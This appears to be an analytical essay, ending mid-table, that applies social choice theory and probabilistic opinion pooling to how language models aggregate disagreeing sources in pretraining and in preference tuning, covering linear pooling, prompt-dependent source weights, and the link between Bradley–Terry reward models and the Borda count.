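Dietrich and List doubt that a rule should preserve every independence that people agree on, since some of it is accidental. For a fair die, "even" and "at most 2" are independent, because the chance of rolling a 2 is 1/6, which is 1/2 times 1/3. "Even" and "at most 3" are not. We learn nothing about the causes of dice rolls from the first pair's independence, and little would be lost if pooling several people's opinions about a possibly loaded die destroyed it. They would require a rule to preserve only independence that reflects the causal structure of the world.

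This reply makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it, because the sources have a good causal reason to consider the drug and the painting unrelated. One could still defend the 0.41 as the opinion of someone who doesn't know which source to trust and would trust source 1 more about everything if the drug worked. That defense is sensible if the sources differ in general reliability, but less convincing if success in pharmacology is no evidence of skill at spotting forgeries.

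### Three judges and an inconsistent majority

Combining yes/no judgments can produce a contradiction. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid (P) and whether the defendant did what it prohibited (Q). The defendant is liable only if both are true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
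| Average, counting yes as 1 and no as 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". The averages in the last row come from *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023), which treats the same opinions as probabilities. These averages are coherent because they describe a situation where "both", "only P" and "only Q" each have a one-in-three chance.

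A unanimity rule can also produce inconsistent judgments. If the court accepts a claim only when all three judges accept it, and rejects it otherwise, it will reject P, Q and "P and Q", which is consistent. But all three judges accept "P or Q", so if the court must also rule on that claim, it will accept that at least one of P and Q is true while rejecting each of them.

The general theorem covers any set of claims with enough logical connections, such as one that contains every "and", "or" and "not" combination of P and Q. For such a set, only dictatorships give complete and consistent verdicts for every profile, treat each claim independently and preserve unanimous verdicts. The result depends on those connections, because a panel that votes on whether there will be a blizzard and whether interest rates will rise can use majority voting on each without ever contradicting itself.

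Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, combine this theorem and the one for linear pooling into a single result. Its axioms, event-wise independence and the preservation of certain unanimous opinions, lead to linear pooling for probabilities and to dictatorship for yes/no judgments. The outcomes differ because a yes/no judgment is like a probability that can only be 0 or 1. If two people with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 disagree, their average is 0.6 or 0.4, which is neither yes nor no. The average is always 0 or 1 only when one person has all the weight, so dictatorship is the only form of linear pooling that works for yes/no judgments.

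Rankings fit the same pattern, because a ranking is a set of yes/no judgments such as "A is better than B" that together form an order. Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, is about rules that turn any profile of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. It has two main requirements:

- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
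- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the individuals order A and B. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ranking version of event-wise independence.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only dictatorships satisfy both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Majority voting on each pair of options meets both requirements but sometimes fails to produce a ranking. If three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

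If people instead give probabilities to comparisons such as "A is better than B", Dietrich and List again get linear pooling, under a unanimity requirement somewhat stronger than Arrow's. The three rankings then yield a probability of 2/3 for each of the majority's preferences. These probabilities are coherent because they would result if each ranking had a one-in-three chance of being correct. This makes sense for a question like which of two bridges is safer, but a question of taste may have no correct ranking to have beliefs about. Dietrich and List also allow the numbers to measure how strongly someone prefers A to B, but those strengths must then obey the laws of probability.

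### When beliefs and values both differ

Many disagreements are about both what is true and what is desirable. Suppose two council members, Ann and Ben, vote on a new road. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that it will bring more traffic into town, and she would welcome the customers. Ben thinks the chance is 10%, and he wants less traffic. Each values the traffic outcome they want at 1 and the opposite at −1, and the road costs each of them 0.1. Both expect a benefit of 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so both vote for the road.

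Suppose the council tries to act as one rational agent, with a single set of probabilities and a single set of values. If it averages its members' beliefs, the probability of more traffic is 0.5. If it also averages their values, both outcomes are worth 0. The road then has an expected value of −0.1, so the council rejects it even though every member wants it.

Unequal weights could fix the problem in this vote, but not in every possible vote. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (Stewart and Ojea Quintana) cites a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1989) that when two Bayesian agents differ in both probabilities and values, any real compromise between them violates the Pareto principle for some choice. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) had already proved an impossibility theorem for groups that pool beliefs and values separately, and Mongin (1995) studied when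 a group can be a consistent Bayesian agent.

It is not obvious that the council should respect this unanimity. Ann and Ben agree only because each thinks the other is wrong about the traffic, and if they settled that question, one of them would oppose the road. The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected the Pareto condition in response to the 1989 theorem. The council could instead average the two expected benefits directly, which gives 0.7, so it would build the road. But the decision then wouldn't rest on a single probability of more traffic, so the council couldn't explain its choice in terms of what it believes and wants.

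### What follows for a language model

A model that reports probabilities can avoid the theorems for judgments and rankings. If its sources were the three judges, it could consistently report 67% for P, 67% for Q and 33% for "P and Q". If it must instead answer yes or no and gives the more likely answer each time, it accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q", just as the majority does. A user who asks only one of the three questions will not see the contradiction.

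The same problem arises when a model names one answer out of several. Suppose it gives the answer with the most support. If 40% of its sources choose A and 60% choose B, it answers B. If half of B's supporters then switch to C, it answers A, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is right. This violates event-wise independence, and by the general theorem every other way of choosing one answer also violates at least one axiom. The theorems cover all possible profiles, but the majority's views are consistent on many real topics, so a model doesn't necessarily contradict itself on every topic.

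Reporting probabilities doesn't help with the conflict over shared evidence, the loss of agreed independence or the problem of differing values, because the theorems behind those problems are already about probabilities. Rounding the probabilities also brings dictatorship back. *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (Wagner, 2014) presents a theorem about opinions that can take only finitely many values, such as whole percentages. With three or more options, only dictatorships satisfy both event-wise independence and the rule that an option everyone gives zero probability must get zero in the pooled result.

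Suppose one source gives three options 33%, 33% and 34%, and another gives them 34%, 33% and 33%. The averages are 33.5%, 33% and 33.5%, which round to 34%, 33% and 34%, a total of 101%. Fixing the total means lowering one number because of the others, which event-wise independence prohibits. A violation of one percentage point is harmless in practice, but forcing a yes or no does far more damage because it is like rounding to the nearest 100 percentage points.

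People can also manipulate a pooled probability by exaggerating. The climate panel's estimates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 average 0.5. The member at 0.7 can claim to be certain and raise the average to 0.6, closer to that member's real opinion. Dietrich and List prove that, except when there is only one claim and its negation, every non-dictatorial rule that preserves unanimity allows this kind of exaggeration for some set of opinions. For a single claim, the panel could use the median, which stays at 0.5 however much the third member exaggerates. With more options, the medians may not add up to one. If three people assign three options the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), every median is 0.2 and the total is 0.6. People who write text or rate answers to influence a model may be able to exaggerate in the same way.

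### Ways out and what they cost

Theorists suggest dropping event-wise independence more often than any other requirement. Wagner and Shattuck (2012), in *An impossibility theorem for allocation aggregation*, call such conditions "radically anti-holistic" because they ignore everything people think about related questions. Without event-wise independence, geometric pooling is allowed and external Bayesianity can be satisfied. The drawback is that opinions about B and C can change the result for A, so whoever decides how to divide up the options can influence the answer. Pooling may also still fail to preserve agreed independence.

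If the three judges drop independence, they could vote on P and Q, the two conditions for liability, and infer the verdict from the results. The defendant is then liable, although two of the three judges think otherwise. If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant wins, but the court can't explain why, since a majority accepts each condition.

For rankings, the Borda count involves the same trade-off. With three options, it gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. If three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B wins by 7 points to 6. If those two move A above C, A wins by 8 to 7, even though nobody has changed whether they rank A above B.

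Stewart and Ojea Quintana keep event-wise independence but don't require the pooled opinion to be a single probability. Their rule returns every weighted average of the sources' opinions, so for the two camps, the probability of A ranges from 0.05 to 0.70. The rule satisfies unanimity preservation, event-wise independence and external Bayesianity together, because updating a linear pool only shifts the weights, and the set already contains the averages for all possible weights. In the example of the drug and the painting, learning that the drug works leaves the range for forgery at 0.1 to 0.9, as both sources would want.

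But a range doesn't show how many people hold each view. One person with a baseless estimate of 0.99 widens it as much as a million people with that estimate would. A range may also be useless for a decision. If a company is liable when the probability of harm is above 0.5, a range from 0.05 to 0.70 doesn't determine whether it is liable. Stewart and Ojea Quintana see the range as common ground from which people can start a joint inquiry, a more modest aim than giving an answer.

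A court, or a model, can also decline to give some verdicts. P, Q and "not both" can't all be true, so a consistent judge accepts at most two of them. This means the three claims can't all have the support of more than two thirds of the judges, and a court that requires more than two thirds will never accept all three. In the example, each claim has exactly two thirds, so the court gives no verdict on any of them. The threshold rises with the number of claims. If ten claims can't all be true but any nine can, the court must require more than nine tenths.

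The model could also pick a source at random and answer every question as that source would. Its answers would then be as consistent as the source's, and no source is made dictator in advance, but a user may get a fringe opinion without knowing it. The model also has to keep the same source throughout. If it picked a new judge for each of the three questions, it would contradict itself about 48% of the time.

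## How text prediction averages disagreeing sources

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, pushes the model towards linear pooling because of how training measures error. For each token, the loss is −log Q(o), where Q(o) is the probability the model gave to the token o that actually came next. The loss is small when Q(o) is high and large when Q(o) is close to zero.

Suppose a passage occurs many times in the training text. Source i wrote a share wᵢ of those occurrences and continued a fraction Pᵢ(o) of them with o. The average loss on the next token is then

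Σᵢ wᵢ Σₒ Pᵢ(o) · (−log Q(o)) = Σᵢ wᵢ · H(Pᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(Pᵢ‖Q).

H(Pᵢ) is the entropy of source i, which measures how unpredictable its continuations are, and the model cannot change it. The model can only reduce the last sum, the weighted average divergence from the sources to the model. Only the linear pool minimises that sum. For the two camps that disagree about A, B and C, the average loss is 1.030 under the linear pool and 1.056 under the geometric pool. The difference is small, but with enough text and a flexible enough model, training should reach the lower loss.

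Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, derive the same result for an idealised learner with unlimited data. They conclude from it that a model matching the average of its sources can't do better than the best of them. If A is the true answer, camp 1 gives it 70% of the time and the pool only 44%.

### Whose texts count

The weights are shares of text, so they needn't match shares of people. Suppose camp 1 consists of 100 people who write 60 posts each, and camp 2 of 4,000 people who write one post each. Camp 1 is about 2% of the people but writes 60% of the posts. The model's probability for A approaches 0.44, while a pool that counted each person once would give about 0.07. People who hold a view but never write about it get no weight. Developers also change the weights when they remove duplicates, filter out pages they consider poor, or train on some collections more than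 once.

Expertise can affect the weights indirectly, though it doesn't appear in the formula. If cardiologists write most of the text about heart drugs, their views get most of the weight on that subject. Zhang and colleagues assume that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and they note that without this assumption a model might outperform its best source.

For real models, the evidence that a view's share of the training text affects the answers is mostly correlational. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify them. Left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining collections. The team also measured how often documents supported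 or opposed eight policy positions, such as stricter migration rules or a larger welfare state. They then put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to the models and collected 2,160 answers to each. The balance of stances in the data correlated with the balance in the models' answers at 0.88, and most of the base models already showed this link.

That is a strong correlation, but it covers only eight issues, and something else about those issues might explain both numbers. It also doesn't identify the pooling rule, because geometric pooling would also move the answers towards whichever side writes more. A correlation therefore can't show that a 60% share of the text becomes a 60% probability. The evidence on factual recall has the same limit. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text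 strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this pattern emerges early in training.

### How a prompt changes the weights

The camps' weights of 0.60 and 0.40 assume that both are equally likely to have written the words in the prompt. If one camp uses those words more often, it wrote a larger share of the passages that look like the prompt, and its weight goes up. Writing Pᵢ(prompt) for the probability that a text from source i contains the prompt, the new weight is

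wᵢ′ = wᵢ · Pᵢ(prompt) / Σⱼ wⱼ · Pⱼ(prompt).

If camp 1 uses the wording three times as often as camp 2, the weights are in the ratio 0.6 × 3 to 0.4 × 1, so camp 1's weight rises to about 0.82. The table assumes that the wording doesn't change what either camp thinks about the question.

| Wording of the prompt | Weight of camp 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both camps | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
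| Three times as common in camp 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Three times as common in camp 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Two people could ask the same question in different words and get different leading answers, even though neither told the model anything about the subject. The effect compounds over a long prompt. If a prompt contains four phrases that camp 1 uses three times as often, and the phrases are independent within each camp, the ratio is multiplied by 81. Camp 1's weight is then 0.99, and the pooled opinion is almost the same as camp 1's.

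Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of updating in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, using small models and artificial text from known sources. In one experiment, half the texts mentioned only "Mr. Dursley" and the other half only "Mr. Wonka", with filler words in between. The trained model's prediction of the name after the first "Mr." in a text was uncertain, but once a name had appeared, the model predicted the same name with high confidence.

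In another experiment, each training sequence recorded the flips of one coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. With three coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, the first flip has a 0.5 probability of heads. If it lands heads, the 75% coin becomes more likely to be the one in use, and the probability of heads on the next flip rises to 0.58. A pool with fixed weights would stay at 0.5. Riechers and colleagues calculated the loss that ideal updating would produce at each position in the sequence, and their trained models came close to it. As with ideal updating, the models' predictions for a fair coin got worse at first, because early flips make it look biased.

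Ordinary text gives only indirect clues about its source, but developers can add direct ones. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents that each began with their web address. Adding a suitable address to the prompt steered the models' output. Scrambled addresses that revealed nothing about the site also helped training, which suggests that the labels work mainly by showing which documents belong together.

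### Why the updating is consistent

Linear pooling with fixed weights fails external Bayesianity. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) cites two complaints about this failure: someone who pools linearly can be led into a series of bets guaranteed to lose money, and is "statically rational, but dynamically irrational".

An ideal text predictor avoids both problems because its weights don't stay fixed. It has a single probability distribution over whole texts and answers a prompt with a conditional probability from that distribution. Conditional probabilities from one distribution are always consistent with each other, so the result is the same whether a text arrives all at once or one sentence at a time. The updated weights are the ones Raiffa proposed for experts who share evidence. A human panel would have to choose to reweight its members this way, but text prediction does it automatically.

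But the updating concerns who is likely to have written the text. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, interpret a source's new weight as reflecting how well that source predicted the data. For a language model the data are the words of the prompt, so weight moves to the camp that best predicted the user's phrasing, which may know no more about the subject than the other camp.

The distinction also explains why averaging can be right for text prediction and wrong for the user. A given text came from either camp 1 or camp 2, and averaging suits such either/or cases, according to Tammet and colleagues. But when a user wants to know whether A is true, both camps may have evidence about the same fact. If both assign A a probability of 0.9 based on independent evidence, the user may have reason to be more confident than that, but a model that predicts their texts should output 0.9.

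Averaging can also connect unrelated claims, as it did with the drug and the forged painting. If the people who write most of the texts supporting a tax also favour a certain diet, a user who mentions supporting the tax will get more answers that favour the diet. These answers correctly reflect who tends to write such sentences, but the user's view on taxes isn't evidence about nutrition.

### Sampling as picking a source

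The linear pool applies to whole texts as well as single words. The probability of a complete answer is Σᵢ wᵢ · Pᵢ(answer), the same as if one source were chosen at random, with probability wᵢ, to write the entire answer. Lee and colleagues identify linear pooling with random dictatorship, which here extends from one word to a whole text.

An ideal model's own words change the weights just as the prompt does, so it doesn't have to choose a source in advance. Before it answers, camp 1 has a weight of 0.60. If it samples "A", that weight rises to 0.42/0.44, or about 0.95, because camp 1 wrote nearly all the texts that give that answer. The reasons that follow will almost always be camp 1's. If it samples "B", camp 1's weight falls to 0.38, and if it samples "C", to 0.18. "B" leaves more doubt about which camp's arguments will come next, but a few more sentences will usually settle it.

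This makes a sampled answer more coherent than the phrase "average opinion" suggests. Suppose the three judges from the contract case each wrote a third of the texts. If a model answers all three legal questions in one text and first accepts P, only judge 1 or 2 could have written that answer. If it then accepts Q, only judge 1 is left, so the model also accepts "P and Q". Contradictions can arise only if the user asks the questions in separate conversations, because the model then samples a judge again for each answer.

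A real text, such as a forum thread, may contain both camps, so a statement from camp 1 can make a reply from camp 2 more likely. In that case, the source that the model continues is the whole argument, with its usual back-and-forth.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, study when a model commits to one source. They imagine a model that writes stories about either cats or dogs, and that has to rewrite the end of a finished cat story after it is deleted. The story stays about a cat if the deleted part is short, but it may become about a dog if the deletion reaches back past the first mention of the cat. The switch can happen within a span of a few words, which Li and colleagues call a critical window. They prove that such windows arise whenever generation narrows from a broad mixture to one part of it.

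They also found critical windows in three chat models working on seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, often where the model made a mistake. The alternatives were correct and incorrect solutions rather than differing opinions, and the models had already been tuned. But the proof applies to any mixture, so there is little reason to expect opinions to behave differently.

A person who reads one answer can't tell how much weight the model gives each of the conflicting views. The answer may be consistent, confident and well argued because it follows one camp, while the next user may get the other camp's case. Asking the same question many times would reveal the weights, but few people do this.

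### Correct and incorrect solutions in the same corpus

Real models have to generalise from limited text, and they may learn one source's answers more easily than another's. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this gives correct answers an advantage beyond their share of the text.

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on each of two versions of a text containing 5,000 computer-generated mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. The models had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each problem appeared twice in the text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, the incorrect solutions contained random errors. In the other, they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding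 a(b + c) as ab + c.

The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

The sum covers every incorrect solution that the error program could have written for the problem, an average of 12 solutions for random errors. Half the solutions to each problem were correct, so a model that reproduced the frequencies would score exactly 50%. Its predictions would be a linear pool of the correct and incorrect texts with equal weights.

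With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% at 86 million parameters. It was 59.4% at the same size on a second corpus, in which each problem had either a correct or an incorrect solution. When the errors followed consistent false rules, the share was 43.5% in the smallest model and 48.8% in the largest, so the correct solution had no advantage. Krestnikov attributes the shares below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

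The advantage over random errors is less robust than it looks from the 59.0% score. Models with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters scored only 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% on the main corpus. Small models also put probability on incorrect solutions that never appeared in training, and the measure counts all of it against the correct answer, so these low scores don't mean that small models favoured mistakes. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the smallest model scored only 64.1% and the largest 99.7%, where a perfect score would be 100%.

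#### Why pairwise tests exaggerate

Many experiments on contradictory training data compare the correct answer with one incorrect answer and count how often the correct one gets more probability. This test favours the correct answer whenever errors take several forms. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and spreads the other 0.50 evenly over 12 mistakes. Each mistake gets about 0.04, so the correct answer is more probable than any single mistake, although the model would be wrong half the time.

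The distortion can be large. In Krestnikov's experiments at 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of its pairwise comparisons, 37.4 points above chance, but its advantage was only 9 points by the share measure. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to two in another experiment, the correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, while its share of the probability stayed at 48%. Krestnikov had treated that rise as evidence of a real preference in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew the claim.

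The same problem occurs in elections, where a candidate can come first because the opposition is split among several others. It doesn't arise with a single consistent false rule, because the correct solution is then compared with only one incorrect solution. The finding that correct solutions have no advantage over consistent errors is therefore the more secure of the two main findings.

#### Errors that a model can predict

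Random errors and consistent rules differ in how well a model can predict them. To study the effect of predictability more directly, Krestnikov trained larger models on corpora that differed in how the program picked each incorrect answer. One version used random errors. In the "learnable" version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error. In a harder version, the error depended on all the numbers in the problem, and the models never learned the pattern. Krestnikov scored all three versions against the same list of possible mistakes, whereas the consistent rule has only one possible mistake per problem.

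| How the program chose the incorrect answer | Correct answer's share, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a fixed pattern the models could not learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By a pattern based on one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The fixed pattern of errors that the models couldn't learn had about the same effect as random errors, so the effect depends on whether the model can predict the errors. When the models could predict them, they gave the correct answer less weight than its share of the text.

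The last row is hard to interpret because its score adds up all the possible mistakes. Compared with only the mistake that the pattern selected, the correct answer still held about 65% of the probability in the model with 474 million parameters. Its low overall share may mean that probability moved towards the false system, or only that the model was less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov's data can't separate these explanations. The title's idea that models favour whatever compresses best is also unproven. When Krestnikov complicated a false rule by adding constants, the correct answer's share didn't rise.

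#### What the experiments add to averaging

An answer's share of the text still has a large effect in these experiments. When Krestnikov paired each correct solution with one, two or four random errors, the correct solution's share was 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. A pure linear pool would give 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The correct solution did better than a linear pool each time, but its share fell by about 20 points as errors were added. When a consistent false rule covered 60% of the problems, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it covered 80%, the model did so in 90%.

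The experiments don't show that training favours true opinions over false ones. A model that has learned algebra can work out the correct solution to a new equation because the solution follows from the equation. Nothing in a question about abortion or immigration lets a model calculate the answer in this way. Opposing camps on such questions also tend to hold fairly consistent views, which makes those views more like the false rules that training failed to filter out. Krestnikov found the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program replaced every "France" with "Japan" and made similar swaps throughout. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs didn't favour the originals.

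A camp whose members agree may still gain weight over one whose members all disagree with one another. This would matter a great deal for opinions, since a coordinated campaign is more predictable than honest disagreement. The correct solutions were predictable in all of Krestnikov's corpora, so no experiment shows what happens when false answers are consistent and true ones vary. The models are also tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

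### Sources that count for more than their share

Other experiments kept the amount of text equal and varied the source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting biographies, for example one written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel. They trained an existing model with 7 billion parameters on five texts of each version. The model then gave the newspaper's claim a higher probability than the novel's for 63.9% of the test statements. The figure was 60.7% for newspaper style over social media style, and 59.5% for texts with correct spelling over misspelled ones. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even.

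These are pairwise comparisons, but each side had only one version of every fact, so split errors can't explain the result. The scores don't measure the size of the effect. A model that gave the newspaper's claim 51% and the novel's 49% would score the same as one that gave them 90% and 10%.

The prompt's wording doesn't explain the result either. If the model were only matching the prompt's style to its sources, a test statement written like a novel should have shifted weight to the novels, but newspapers still won 64.8% of those comparisons.

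Li and colleagues suspected that models favour claims written in some styles because those claims usually agree with the rest of the training text. To test this, they trained a model on contradictory claims about fictional people, attributed to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of the people, additional texts without a named source mostly supported the first group. For the others, the training text contained only one claim from each group, but the model still came to favour the first group's claims. When the additional texts supported both groups equally, it favoured neither.

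Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with meaningless tags in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a model on statements that assigned nicknames to famous people, and on questions and answers about those nicknames. Statements with one tag always matched the answers, and statements with the other tag never did. They then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, without any answers. The model made more use of the new statements whose tag had been reliable before.

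The effect was small. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size, but it disappeared when the famous person's name came before the nickname. The team couldn't explain why, on one direct test, statements with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable tag.

Neither study contradicts the derivation of linear pooling, because the derivation assumes the model has enough text on every question. When a fact appears only once or twice, the model has to estimate how other texts would report it, and a source that has agreed with other texts before is a sensible guide. The result is not linear pooling with weights set by share of text, because a newspaper's influence on the model's prediction of one person's birthplace depends on what the newspaper printed about other people. This dependence violates event-wise independence.

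The weights in these experiments reflect a source's reliability only in the sense of how well it agrees with the rest of the training text. A newspaper would therefore gain influence on other topics by repeating a common mistake and lose influence by being the only one to report the truth.

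## How preference tuning aggregates disagreeing judges

Text prediction averages probabilities, but preference tuning uses votes between pairs of responses. Under ideal conditions, the usual method of fitting a reward model to those votes ranks responses by their Borda count. This can change which answer comes first. If the two camps write the training text, the linear pool puts A first with a probability of 0.44, but if they judge the model's responses instead, the reward model puts B first.

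Suppose 60% of the annotators belong to camp 1 and rank the answers A, B, C, while 40% belong to camp 2 and rank them B, C, A. These percentages are now shares of the judgments. Annotators may not resemble the people who wrote the pretraining text, so a real model may weight the camps differently in pretraining and tuning.

### One score for each response

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y a score r(y), called its reward, and predicts how often a judge will prefer y to another response z:

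predicted P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted split is even. If y's reward is higher by 1, y is predicted to win 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. The predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so one reward can be set to zero. Developers choose the rewards that minimise the average of −log(predicted probability of the judge's pick). This is the loss used in text prediction, applied to picks instead of words.

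*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the assumption of a shared judgment among the method's statistical challenges. The two camps violate that assumption, and no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. 60% of the annotators prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C, so A's reward would have to be 0.41 higher than B's and 0.41 higher than C's. B and C would then have equal rewards, yet every annotator prefers B to C. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

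| Comparison | Annotators who pick the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model predicts that most annotators prefer B to A, when most of them prefer A to B.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

A response's Borda count, expressed as a probability instead of points, is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If every pair of answers is equally common, A's count is 0.6 (the average of 0.6 and 0.6), B's is 0.7 (the average of 0.4 and 1), and C's is 0.2 (the average of 0.4 and 0). The rewards put the answers in the same order, and a short proof shows that they always do.

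The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons for one prompt and a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. Let D(z) be the probability of drawing response z for a comparison, and let P(y ≻ z) be the actual share of annotators who prefer y to z. The average loss on a single pair is

−P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z ≻ y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

Raising r(y) slightly changes this loss at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out over all the rivals z:

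Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda count, with a response drawn against itself counting as a tie. The left-hand side is an increasing function of y's reward, and this function is the same for every response. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The table gives an example of the equation. The fitted model gets every comparison wrong, but its two predictions for A average 60%, which is A's actual average. The averages for B and C also match.

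Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford (1957), and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that a single set of scores had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in close to its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) stated it for RLHF, treating an annotator's identity as "hidden context" that affects the picks but is never an input to the reward model.

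Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the result on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Every judge valued an option below 0.8 at the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half the judges valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so the average value rose smoothly across the whole range. But the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to about 0.45 at 0.8, because half the judges rank options from there upwards at the bottom. The learned rewards followed the Borda count rather than the average.

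Borda therefore rewards broad acceptability. B wins because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of the annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their rankings. If camp 1 reported A > C > B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6.

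Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) contrast RLHF with an election, where every voter can rank every candidate. In RLHF, each annotator compares only a few responses, few annotators see any given response, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. The standard method matches the Borda count under the theorem's assumptions, but limited data or a limited reward model can make the result differ.

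### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Many developers collect several judgments on each pair, treat the minority's picks as noise, and keep only the majority's choice. In the case of the two camps, this turns the 60% support for A over B, and for A over C, into 100%. A now wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and C wins none. Fitting rewards to these labels therefore ranks A first. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win.

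If A always beats B and B always beats C, widening the gaps between their rewards always lowers the loss, so no finite rewards are optimal. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty on large rewards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that, with this penalty, each response's observed win rate equals its predicted win rate plus a fixed multiple of its reward. That sum still rises with the reward, so the proof still holds.

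A step that looks like data cleaning has thus changed the winner from B to A. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says developers have to choose whether to preserve disagreement or average it out, and finds that technical reports often justify decisions like this only partly or not at all.

The majority label also depends on which annotators are counted. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the majority judgment of how harmful responses are among all annotators with the majority in subgroups. Counting only the most consistent annotators flipped the label on 17 prompts, and counting only the least consistent flipped it on 11. The consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, so treating everyone's inconsistency as random noise would bias the labels towards leniency.

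### From rewards to answer probabilities

The reward model only scores responses. To find what the language model does with the scores, write π(y) for the tuned model's probability of response y and π₀(y) for the starting model's. In this notation, the tuning objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀).

Now define a new distribution, π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum that makes it add up to one. Substituting it into the objective gives

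(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The best tuned model is therefore π\*, the starting model multiplied by the exponential of the reward, with β controlling how strongly the reward changes the starting model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, leads to the same result in their setting.

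If the starting model is the linear pool of the two camps, tuning with the Bradley–Terry rewards changes its answers as follows.

| Tilt strength β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tuning) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
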